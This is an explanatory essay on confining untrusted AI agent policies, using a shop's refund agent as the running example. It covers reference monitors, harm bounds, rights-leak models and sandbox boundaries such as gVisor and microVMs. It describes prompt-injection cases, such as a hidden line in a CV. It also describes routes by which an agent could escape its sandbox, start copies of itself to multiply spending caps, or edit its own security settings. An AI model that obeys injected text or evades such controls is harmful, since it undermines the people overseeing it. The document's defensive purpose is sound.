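# Running Untrusted Agent Policies with Limited Privileges

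## Untrusted policies, privileges and protection domains

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task step by step. It reads some input, takes an action, and uses the result to choose the next action. The part that chooses actions is the agent's policy. In many current agents, the policy is a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and the actions are calls to tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service. In a robot, the policy may be a learned controller. A policy can also be an ordinary script written by a contractor or generated by another machine.

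Running an untrusted policy with limited privileges means putting it in its own compartment, allowing it only a few direct operations, and leaving enforcement to a small amount of separate code that people have checked. The technique is much older than language models. Most of the vocabulary dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when operating systems had to run strangers' programs side by side on one expensive machine.

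Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. When a customer emails, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes a refund, sends an instruction to the payment service and replies to the customer. The agent's policy is a language model the shop rents from a supplier. What is the worst this agent could do to the shop, and what would the shop need to know to answer that?

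### Why nobody can vouch for the policy

Here, "untrusted" means that nobody has established what the policy will do on the inputs it will meet. The policy need not be malicious. The shop is in this position for several reasons. Another company built the model, and a machine may have written some of the code around it, which perhaps no one at the shop has read closely. The model is also opaque because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule, as engineers sometimes can for conventional software. Finally, the agent reads mail from strangers, which affects what it does.

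Inspection helps with some policies, such as a contractor's script, which a patient reviewer can read. A learned model can't be read in a comparable way, and one that behaved well in every test may later receive an email unlike any in those tests. So it is worth looking for limits that hold without any knowledge of the policy.

### Privilege and authority

A privilege is an operation that a component may perform directly. A component's authority is everything it can bring about, either directly or through other components that act for it. For example, a program might have permission to write files to a folder but not to send mail. If a separate mailer sends each file in that folder to the address on its first line, the program has the authority to send mail to any address.

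In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission (their word for a privilege) from authority using two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file and send messages to Bob, but Bob has no permission to read the file. If Alice sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it, although his permissions haven't changed. His authority depends on both who holds which permissions and how Alice behaves.

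An analyst can therefore find an upper limit on authority in two ways. The first is to ignore behaviour, assume that every program passes on everything it can, and trace the permitted connections. This can reliably show that a program lacks some authority, but otherwise shows only that it might have it. The second is to take account of what some of the programs actually do, which gives a tighter limit. If the shop's mailer only ever writes to the address on the order record, the refund agent cannot use it to reach a stranger, but the shop is then relying on the mailer to be correct. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and the bounds on them, using a small object-oriented calculus.

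The way a system grants access matters as much as the amount it grants. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. With `cp`, the user's command shell passes two file names as plain text, so `cp` needs access to all of the user's files in order to open whichever ones the user names. With `cat` and redirection, the shell opens the two files itself and passes the open files to `cat`, which needs no other access, although an ordinary Unix system still gives it access to the user's other files. An open file passed this way works much like a capability, which is an unforgeable token that names an object and carries the right to use it in stated ways. In the shop, the equivalent of `cp` would be a login to the whole order database together with an order number, while the equivalent of `cat` would be a token for reading one order.

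### Domains, kernels and the reference monitor

A protection domain is a part of a system with its own fixed set of privileges, separated from the other parts. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes one of the simplest mechanisms for separating domains. A special processor register holds two numbers: the lowest memory address the current program may use and how many locations beyond it the program may use. The hardware checks every memory reference against these numbers and refuses any outside the range. A program that could change the numbers could escape these limits, so the hardware accepts new ones only while a certain bit is on, and only the supervisor program runs with that bit on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor at a planned entry point.

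The supervisor in this design is a trusted kernel, the code that enforces the separation and the access rules. If it fails, they break. Access rules state what each component may do. (Much of the security literature calls them a "security policy", which is different from an agent's policy.) The trusted computing base includes the kernel and all the other hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold, so here it also includes the register and the bit. A component is "trusted" if the protection depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. If the shop relies on its mailer to use only the address on the order, the mailer is part of the trusted computing base, even if nobody at the shop realizes it.

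*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set the standard that engineers still use for the code that checks privileges, called a reference monitor. The monitor compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program may do. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter the check could get around it. It must run every time, because any programs that escape it become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody knows whether it works.

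Anderson checked a Honeywell computer of the day against these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but to read or write a device, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. This made the operating system part of the security mechanism. Together with its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. Agents can fail the requirements in simpler ways. In one of the eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues review, a coding agent had write access to its own security settings. They propose preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any change.

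A channel is any path, intended or not, by which a component can affect or inform something outside its domain. The mail folder and the refund agent's reply to the customer are both channels. The time a program takes to finish is also a channel if someone outside can measure it. Miller and Shapiro leave unintended channels like this one out of their analysis because they study a system's rules, not its implementation. Butler Lampson gave the name "confinement problem" to the problem of stopping a borrowed program from leaking the data it works on. Solving it requires dealing with both intended and unintended channels.

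### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. They instead offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Five of these apply most directly to untrusted policies.

- Least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an error, and it also shortens the list of programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege.
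- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object. Designers should be wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime.
- Fail-safe defaults: without an explicit permission there is no access. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and people soon complain. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, and nobody notices.
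- Economy of mechanism: the protection code should be small and simple. Normal use does not exercise improper access paths, so it will not reveal them, and someone has to find them by reading the code line by line.
- Least common mechanism: users should share as little machinery as possible, because anything they share is a possible path for information between them. If the refund agent keeps one set of notes for all customers, the notes are such a path.

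The remaining three principles are open design (protection should not depend on keeping the design secret), separation of privilege (a lock should need two keys, held by different people) and psychological acceptability (the mechanism must be easy for people to use correctly). Saltzer and Schroeder regarded all eight as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer should look for trouble wherever one is violated.

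Least privilege is the most famous of the eight principles, but Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether it asks for the least permission or the least authority, and they think the difference is enormous. The program with the mail folder shows why, because it looks almost harmless if we only count its permissions. The shop's losses depend on what a component can cause, so authority is the quantity to keep small.

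### What is different about a language-model agent

Least privilege assumes that someone can say what a job requires. This is possible for a phone app because it does a fixed set of things. Its developer asks for permissions to match, and a reviewer can compare the request with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no fixed code to inspect, because the model in effect composes a new program for each request, and that no one knows the task until the user states it.

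In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project's tracker to report that the work is done. The right access rules follow from that request. The agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may not touch anything else in the tracker or the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different rules. The system could wipe the agent's working memory and derive new rules from the new request. This is secure, but it discards context that the agent may need. If the system keeps the context, it has to work out the new rules while that context contains untrusted text from the web.

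That text is dangerous because it can contain a prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve them for interview, and the model may do so. An email to the refund agent can contain a similar line.

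David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers prevent that attack by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, wherever the text came from. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be completely preventable, and advises designers to regard the model as "inherently confusable" and to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside it.

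*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several defences inside the model, including training it to give some instructions priority over others and marking untrusted text with special symbols, and concludes that they reduce the risk but do not solve the problem in general. The size of the reduction is hard to compare across studies because they use different agents, attacks and measures of success. Prompt injection through outside content is already prevalent in live deployments, according to a large field study cited in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

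A filter that removed every instruction from incoming text would also remove instructions the agent needs. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent learns how to use a tool by reading its documentation, which is also outside text that changes what the agent does. They liken this to dynamic code loading, where a program fetches new code and runs it immediately. Web browsers can do this constantly with the scripts in web pages because they know which address each script came from and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks, devices and services a program can reach. The origin of the instructions an agent picks up is hard to establish, and nothing contains them as firmly as the browser's sandbox contains scripts.

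### The central claim and its conditions

If the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, the protection has to come from outside the model. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many recent designs are moving in this direction, enforcing boundaries through the structure of the system rather than through instructions in a prompt. These designs rely on the premise that limits on what a component can do hold whatever it tries to do. A policy with no route to the payroll records cannot read them, whether it is sound, defective or following instructions in a stranger's email.

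*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a test with 649 prompt injections, all of which had worked against a single agent that held all the tools. Dividing the tools between separate agents cut the success rate to 0.31 per cent, or two attacks. Keeping the tools together and only forcing the text into a rigid data format cut it to 14.18 per cent. With both measures in place, no attacks succeeded. These results favour dividing the tools over restricting the format, but they come from one benchmark, and attacks that worked on the undivided agent are weak evidence about attacks designed for the divided one. The rigid format stopped the two attacks that got past the division, so they presumably travelled in the messages between the agents, using authority that a list of each agent's tools would not have shown.

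Christodorescu and colleagues state that a system with a sound kernel and sound access rules stays secure even if it contains untrusted components, but that an assessment covers only the versions, kinds of request and rules that the assessors examined. A change to the kernel or the boundary calls for a new assessment.

The claim also depends on three conditions, each of which can fail independently. The first is that the kernel is correct. Researchers have proved that one small kernel, seL4, meets its written specification, but most systems rely on far more code, which no one has proved correct. The second is that the limits cover every channel. The shop may block the agent's internet access but forget that the agent's reply to one customer can leak other customers' data.

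The third is that the privileges granted are tolerable, which isolation cannot ensure. An agent allowed to pay refunds could pay the wrong ones. David C measures the danger by the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The article also reports a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, this rule would stop the agent from paying refunds once it had read its first customer email, because customers cannot pay themselves refunds. A shop that wants refunds paid without human involvement has to grant the agent more privileges than the rule allows and decide how much money it can afford to lose.

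## Setting a limit on the harm a policy can do

The shop can calculate that loss before anyone builds the system. This harm bound is the largest loss possible if the policy makes the worst use of its authority. It doesn't depend on how likely that is, so the shop can calculate it without judging how well the supplier trained the model. Most of the work is in compiling a complete account of what the agent can cause, which the calculation requires.

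### From assets to a sum

The shop first lists the assets: the money in the refund account, customers' personal data, order records, warehouse stock and customers' trust. For each asset, it then lists the operations that touch it. For instance, money leaves the refund account when the payment service accepts a refund instruction, and personal data can leave in any reply the agent writes.

An agent with no privilege to ship anything could still give away stock if the warehouse automatically sends a replacement whenever an order has the status "lost in the post" and the agent may edit that status. A cap on refunds would not limit this loss. The shop will find a route like this only by tracing what other components do with the agent's output. It could limit replacements as well as refunds, but taking away the agent's right to edit the status is simpler, and the figures below assume that the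 shop has done so.

For each kind of action that remains, the worst case is:

largest loss per action × actions allowed per day × days until detection

The harm bound is the sum of these products, plus the loss from any single irreversible act. Deleting the only copy of the order history, for example, does all its damage at once, so neither a daily limit nor a quick review reduces the loss. The refund agent can't delete anything, so its bound on financial loss includes only refunds.

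| Limits on the refund agent | Calculation | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, with £500,000 in the account | the whole account | £500,000 |
| £200 a refund, 100 refunds a day, review after two days | £200 × 100 × 2 | £40,000 |
| The same, plus a daily total of £5,000 | £5,000 × 2 | £10,000 |
| The same, for ten copies with separate counters | £5,000 × 2 × 10 | £100,000 |

Without a cap, a single instruction could empty the account, and a quick review would only reveal the loss sooner. If the bank tops up the account automatically, the loss could exceed £500,000. Once there is a limit on the daily total, the £200 cap on each payment no longer affects the maximum total loss, but it still limits the damage from one mistaken payment.

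The mistake in the last row is easy to make. Suppose an engineer starts nine more copies of the agent from the same settings file during a busy season, and each copy keeps its own count. Every copy stays within its limit, but the shop's exposure is ten times what the manager thinks. A single counter attached to the account fixes this by checking and updating the total in one step, so that two copies cannot both spend the same last £200. With separate counters, an agent that could start copies of itself could spend the entire account balance.

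The worst loss also depends on how the limit defines a day. If the counter resets at midnight, a two-day period that begins at noon includes parts of three calendar days, so the worst loss is £15,000. If the counter covers the previous 24 hours instead, the worst loss is £10,000.

The time until detection is the least reliable number in the calculation. The payment service can enforce a cap, but a review depends on a person who may be ill, or who may check only one refund in twenty. The time must also include how long it takes to stop the agent. If a reviewer notices a problem on Friday but doesn't report it until Monday, the agent can keep paying refunds for three more days. A policy making the worst use of its authority would pay refunds that look ordinary, and if nobody ever recognizes them, £5,000 a day empties the account in 100 days.

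A tighter limit can also delay legitimate payments. On the day of a product recall, customers might be owed £8,000, but the agent would stop at £5,000 and leave the rest to a member of staff. The shop has to weigh that delay against the loss it can bear.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Each of these caps relies on a mechanism that checks the agent's actions and blocks the ones that break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules such a mechanism can enforce. His monitor checks each step of a running program before it executes and halts the program if that step would break the rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating-system protection work this way.

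Such a monitor works under three restrictions. It has access only to the current run, so the rule must judge each run without comparing it with other possible runs. It has no information about future steps, so it cannot allow a forbidden beginning on the chance that later steps will make the run acceptable. It must also act after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any rule enforceable under these restrictions is a safety property, which means roughly that some identifiable bad thing never happens.

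Formally, a set G of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every run σ outside G, there is some i such that no continuation of σ[..i], the first i steps of σ, belongs to G. Every violation therefore happens at a definite point, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where sending is allowed, and moves to "file read" at the first read. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it. The shop's daily total works the same way, with the running total as the state. If the agent has paid out £4,900 and tries to issue a £200 refund, the monitor halts the agent. It could instead refuse the refund and let the agent continue. Schneider notes that adding this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable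 rules.

He also says that such a monitor can't enforce the rule that a seller who has taken payment must provide the service. The monitor can prevent a paid seller from doing anything else, but it can't make the seller deliver. A seller who has done nothing so far might still deliver later, so the rule is never definitely broken at any step. For the same reason, the shop's monitor can stop the agent from paying too much but can't guarantee that every customer owed a refund receives one.

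Adding a deadline does not always make a rule enforceable. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot enforce it because halting the program does not stop the clock. The monitor can enforce the rule if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds.

This matters for the review in the shop's calculation. A monitor can't enforce the deadline "a person checks the refunds every two days", because it can't make the person turn up, but it can block refunds unless someone has signed off the ledger in the past 48 hours. If the reviewer is ill, refunds stop. The £10,000 figure then depends much less on anyone's diligence, although it still depends on the reviewer recognizing a bad refund.

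Leaks of information are even harder to prevent. Whether a reply reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and a monitor that watches one run cannot make that comparison. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, that blocks the leak along with much else. The refund agent has to read an order and then answer the customer, so that ban would make it useless, and the shop will need narrower limits on outgoing data.

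Schneider's result also comes with a practical warning that a rule about sending holds only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including ways buried deep in the system. A refund cap that overlooks the automatic replacements has this defect, because the monitor would enforce the cap perfectly while replacement stock still left the warehouse.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), later corrected the result by showing that the original class is only an upper limit, since it includes some rules that no monitor can enforce. A monitor is itself a program, and there are questions about programs that no program can answer in every case. The shop's caps avoid this problem because checking them takes only addition and comparison.

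### Rejecting rules that the kernel cannot enforce

It is easy to write a rule that is meant to block an operation but only reports it. BPFENCE, a system Galletta (2026) describes in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, catches this mistake before the rule goes into use. It builds on eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the operating-system kernel when chosen events occur. Some of these programs run before an operation completes and can block it, while others run after the event and can only report it.

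BPFENCE's compiler sorts rules by whether a violation could come from an event the kernel can block, an event it can only observe, or an expired deadline. An operator may attach "deny" or "kill" only to rules of the first kind. The compiler rejects a rule if the operator requests a block that the kernel cannot carry out. Galletta proves that this classification is sound and that the compiled monitors match the meaning of the rules.

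In the main example, a process reads a private login key, connects to another machine through the usual remote-login port, and then tries to start a program. Each step is ordinary by itself. The rule tracks the first two steps and kills the process at the third, which it can do because the kernel can intercept all three. Galletta then adds a second clause to the same set of rules, requiring a process to close every file within five seconds of opening it. The kernel can intercept both opening and closing, but the whole set can now only raise alerts, because a process could violate it just by letting five seconds pass. An operator who wants the kill to work would presumably put the deadline in a separate set.

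The guarantees have limits. The example runs one monitor per process, much like one counter per copy of the agent, and Galletta assumes that an attacker doesn't try to evade a known rule by spreading the steps over several processes. The trusted computing base includes the entire Linux kernel, the compiler, the program that loads the rules, and the hardware. Because the rules are checked against one run at a time, rules about information flow still can't be enforced, as in Schneider's work.

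### When rights can spread

So far the agent's rights have stayed fixed. But many systems let programs pass rights to one another, so the agent may later be able to do things its current rights don't allow. The shop wants to know whether any sequence of permitted steps could give the agent the right to read the whole customer file.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a right can leak. They represented a system as a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each thing it might use. Each cell holds rights such as "read" or "own". A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that didn't have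 it before.

Harrison and colleagues' proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, moving one cell at a time. Each program in the table represents one cell of the tape and owns the program for the next cell, which keeps the cells in order. Each program also holds a right that represents the symbol in its cell, and the program at the machine's current position holds another that represents the machine's current state. Commands imitate the machine's moves by deleting and adding rights, and they create a new program when the machine reaches fresh tape. The right that represents the machine's final state therefore leaks if and only if the machine finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary machine will finish, so no general method can tell whether a right will leak.

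The result rules out a single method that works for all systems, but an engineer may still prove that one particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues gave a method for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they conceded that such systems are not very realistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in their analysis of how hard this restricted case is, but it does not affect the general result.) The question is also decidable when no command can create new programs or objects, but the work can grow so fast with the size of the table that it may never finish in practice.

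A designer can do much better by choosing the rules for passing rights with this question in mind. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, contrasts the undecidability result with the take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year. In that model, answering the question takes time proportional to the size of the system. Programs and files are nodes, and rights are labelled arrows between them. A program with "take" over another node can copy any right that node holds. A program with "grant" over another node can give that node any right the program holds. Programs can also give up rights and create new nodes with any rights they choose over them.

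In the shop, three nodes are enough to show how this works:

agent —take→ mailer —read→ customer file

The mailer can read the customer file because it has to look up addresses. The agent has no arrow to the file. But it can take the mailer's "read" right, and after one step it has an arrow of its own:

agent —read→ customer file

Reversing the first arrow, so that the mailer has "take" over the agent, doesn't keep the agent from obtaining the right to read the customer file if the mailer cooperates. The agent creates an empty folder as a new node, with "take" and "grant" over it. The mailer takes "grant" over the folder from the agent and uses it to give the folder the right to read the customer file. The agent then takes that right from the folder. When every node is an active program, the general test is that one program can obtain a right if another already holds it and a chain of take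 and grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects the two. The customer file is passive, but the test still applies because no chain here runs through it. Deleting the arrow between the agent and the mailer breaks the only chain, so the agent can never obtain the right.

Whether cooperation is a realistic worry depends on the mailer. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted programs from the table before testing for leaks, since otherwise anyone entitled to hand out a right makes the system look unsafe. In the first graph, removing the mailer would also remove the route through it, so the test would miss that leak. The shop is safer keeping the mailer in the graph and assuming only that it never starts a transfer. Under that assumption, the second graph is safe but the first is not, because in the first the agent can take the right without help.

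The take-grant rules as given here track only rights, so they miss copies of data like the ones Alice sent to Bob. Harrison and colleagues could represent such a transfer with a command that gives the reader the right and immediately deletes it, so the leak shows up in the table. For an agent as simple as the shop's, it is best to avoid the problem by giving the agent no right to take, grant or create anything. Its rights then stay as the shop set them, and the shop can find its authority by following a finite number of arrows, including the ones that carry data.

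### Whether a sandbox has to predict the policy

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the more sweeping argument that containment can fail in principle. It considers a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more capable than the most gifted people. If nobody could contain such an agent even in theory, one might wonder how useful a sandbox is for less capable policies.

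The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is close to the one about rights. Suppose a program called Harm could examine any program and its input and correctly report whether running it would harm people. For any Turing machine, one can write a new program that first runs the machine and then performs a harmful act. The new program does harm exactly when the machine finishes. Harm could therefore be used to determine whether any given machine finishes, which no program can do. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its language contains at least one explicitly harmful operation. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

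The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on how the paper defines "contain". In the paper, a machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The strategy must stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A sandbox is meant to do only the first. It blocks an operation in every run, including runs that would have used it harmlessly, so it doesn't have to distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones.

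A monitor that forbids the harmful operation can handle the composite program in the proof without knowing whether the Turing machine will finish. It lets the machine run indefinitely and blocks the operation if the program ever attempts it. Hamlen and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk that starts the computer. No general method can tell beforehand whether an arbitrary program will obey the rule, but a monitor can check each write as the program attempts it. The shop's daily total also works without a forecast, but it blocks some honest refunds on a recall day.

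So the theorem rules out the plan of inspecting any given policy, certifying it as harmless and then running it without restrictions. Limiting what a policy can do is still possible, because the theorem assumes that the machine's language includes a harmful operation, and a sandbox is designed to exclude such operations.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this by allowing for approximate methods, whose error rate may be very small but never reaches zero. The earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), points out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none of them will start a nuclear war, but adds that the same confidence may not be justified for a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues call containment impossible in the 2016 abstract, but claim this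 only of "total containment" in the 2021 abstract.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied differently in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work on particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, CSER argues, engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs and whose behaviour is easier to analyse. This is a fair answer to the theorem, but the shop's rented model is opaque, so the argument from limits is more useful to the shop.

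However, withholding harmful operations works only when the harm needs an operation that the designer can identify and do without. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss a machine that takes no actions and only answers questions, but can still affect the world by persuading the people who read its answers. They mention a proposal to restrict such a machine to answering yes or no, which would greatly limit what it can communicate but also make it much less useful. The refund agent has to write to customers in full sentences, so text is among its permitted operations, and a monitor that counts messages or pounds cannot judge what a sentence will lead someone to do.

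### Harms that resist a number

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an electric heater because it smells of burning. The agent refuses and adds that the smell is normal and will pass. The customer keeps using the heater. The agent has stayed within its refund cap and leaked no data, but the worst possible result is a fire. "Largest loss per action" has no sensible value here, because the loss depends on what the customer does next and on facts about the heater that the shop may not have.

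A rate limit still caps the number of replies containing bad advice, though not how bad the advice can be. If the agent may send 150 replies a day and someone reviews them after two days, at most 300 such replies can go out before the review. The shop can reduce its exposure further by passing any message that mentions smoke, burning or injury to a member of staff, although an agent that misunderstands a message may also fail to recognize that it should be passed on. A check outside the agent, on the customer's original words, would at least not share the agent's misunderstanding.

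The shop can measure only part of the harm from leaked personal data. It can count the records the agent is able to read in two days, and it can keep that number low with access rules that open only the order under discussion. Putting a price on each record is much harder. A leaked address is a nuisance for most customers but could be a catastrophe for someone hiding from a violent former partner, and multiplying the number of records by an average price would obscure that customer's much greater risk.

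Slow damage is also difficult to limit because each action may look acceptable on its own. An agent that is slightly less generous to customers who write poor English may never produce a reply that a reviewer would flag. Only a comparison across many customers would reveal the pattern, and a monitor that watches one action at a time does not make that comparison. The loss on each action is small, but the time until detection has no clear limit, so multiplying the two does not give a meaningful limit on the total harm.

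It is better to list such harms separately than to invent a monetary figure for them and add it to the total. The shop can defend the figure of £10,000 in refunds, but not a total that includes a guess. Its record would list that figure alongside the number of customer records the agent can read and the 300 replies it can send unreviewed. If the shop cannot accept the exposed records or the unreviewed replies, a tighter refund cap will not help. It has to take that operation away from the agent or require a person to approve each use.

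## Choosing the isolation boundary

Taking an operation away from the agent works only if the agent can't get it back by breaking out of the software that confines it. The £10,000 figure assumes that every refund passes through a cap. If the payment service's master key is stored on the same server as the agent, and the agent breaks out and finds it, the agent can issue refunds that bypass the cap.

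The shop rents its model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The shop can put a boundary only around the part it runs itself, which is the program that sends emails to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. Suppose a customer attaches a receipt, and the model writes a short script to read it. The script requests the file `receipt.pdf`. A hostile script could instead request the payment key, or send a malformed request designed to trigger a bug in the code that handles it. Boundaries differ mainly in which code handles the script's requests.

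### One file-open request, six boundaries

On an ordinary Linux machine, a program opens a file by making a system call, which is a request to the operating-system kernel. The kernel finds the file, checks whether the user may read it, and returns a file descriptor, a number the program uses to read the contents.

A process sandbox keeps this route and adds checks to it. Two common ones on Linux are seccomp, which filters system calls, and Landlock, which restricts files and network ports. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) explains that seccomp has access only to the system call's number and the values in the processor's registers. The file name is elsewhere in memory, so seccomp can't distinguish the receipt from the payment key. Seccomp lets the call through, Landlock compares the path with the folders the script may use, and the host's kernel opens the file. Bubblewrap, another Linux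 tool, gives the program a private view of the file system that contains only chosen folders. Seatbelt enforces similar rules in the macOS kernel. With all of these tools, the script still makes its requests to the host's kernel, so a bug in any permitted system call may let the script escape.

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the system. When the script opens the receipt, the kernel searches the container's files, and the payment key isn't among them unless someone put it there. But the container still uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, points out that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects all of them.

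gVisor puts a second kernel in between, one that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the script's system call and passes it to a component called the Sentry, which reimplements much of Linux in the Go programming language. The Sentry normally can't open files on the host. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it sends the request to a helper process, the Gofer, which opens the receipt and passes back the open file. The shell does the same for `cat`. (An option called directfs relaxes this and lets the Sentry open files itself.)

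A script that took over the Sentry would still have to get past the host's kernel, and it would have few ways to attack it. *Gvisor inside* (2018) found that the Sentry could make only 55 kinds of system call to the host at that time, and none of them opened a file or a network connection. According to the project's gVisor introduction for security researchers, the Sentry and the host's kernel also share no code, so an attacker would need a separate flaw in each.

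A small virtual machine, or microVM, gives the script a complete Linux kernel running on simulated hardware. This guest kernel handles the system call and searches its own virtual disk. If it needs data from the disk, a host program called a virtual machine monitor reads the data from an ordinary file. A script that takes over the guest kernel must still attack the simulated devices or the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its customers' code, simulates only a few devices. Kata Containers runs each container in a microVM. If the shop shares a folder with the virtual machine, host software must open files for the guest, and the script can attack that software too.

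The gVisor developers warn that virtualization hardware doesn't make a system secure by itself. Code that simulates a device can be more complicated than a system call, and the monitor on the host often runs without a sandbox. The developers have a rival design to promote, but their point is fair, and it applies most to virtual machines with many devices.

WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and cannot make system calls, only call functions the runtime provides. To open the receipt, it names a file within a folder the runtime has already opened for it. The runtime checks that the path stays inside the folder, then makes the system call itself. The script could exploit a bug in the runtime's compiler or in the functions the runtime provides to gain all the access the runtime's process has.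 Linux takes a related approach inside the kernel with eBPF, whose verifier checks each program before it runs.

If the script runs on a separate computer, that computer's kernel opens the file from its own disk, and the shop's main server is not involved. The script can reach the main server only through services that respond over the network. This separation protects the main server much less if the separate computer holds passwords for everything on the main server.

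### What the boundaries cost

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) list start-up times for several of these boundaries. They timed the container tool Docker and their own process sandbox, also called Sandlock, on a modest Linux workstation. They don't describe how they obtained the other times, so those are rough. The table's figures for gVisor's runtime overhead come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare.

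| Boundary | Shared with the host | Trusted code in the agent's reach | Start-up | Running cost | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel and permitted files | Very large: the host kernel, plus about 7,000 lines for Sandlock | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap (2026) | None measurable for Sandlock in a database test (2026) | Use files, ports or system calls outside the rules |
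| Container | Kernel | Very large: the host kernel | About 300 ms for Docker (2026) | About 24 per cent lower throughput in the same test (2026) | Use files outside its image and shared folders |
| gVisor | Hardware and a short list of system calls | Moderate: the Sentry, the Gofer and part of the host kernel | About 200 ms (2026) | 20–40 per cent on sequential reads, 2–5 ms per new connection (2026) | Use Linux features that gVisor lacks |
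| Small virtual machine | Hardware and any shared folder | Small to moderate: the hypervisor, monitor and simulated devices | About 100 ms for Firecracker (2026) | Memory for a second kernel | Use the host's devices or run programs for another operating system |
| WebAssembly | The runtime's process | Moderate: the runtime and its compiler | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Run ordinary programs without recompiling them |
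| Separate computer | The network | Varies: the services that respond to it | A full boot, or none if left on | A second machine to buy and maintain | Use anything not offered over the network |

How much this overhead matters depends on the work. A 300-millisecond start-up time is a nuisance if it recurs for dozens of short commands a minute, but hardly noticeable if it occurs once per customer email. *Caging the Agents* gives 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for a single model response, far more than any of the start-up times in the table.

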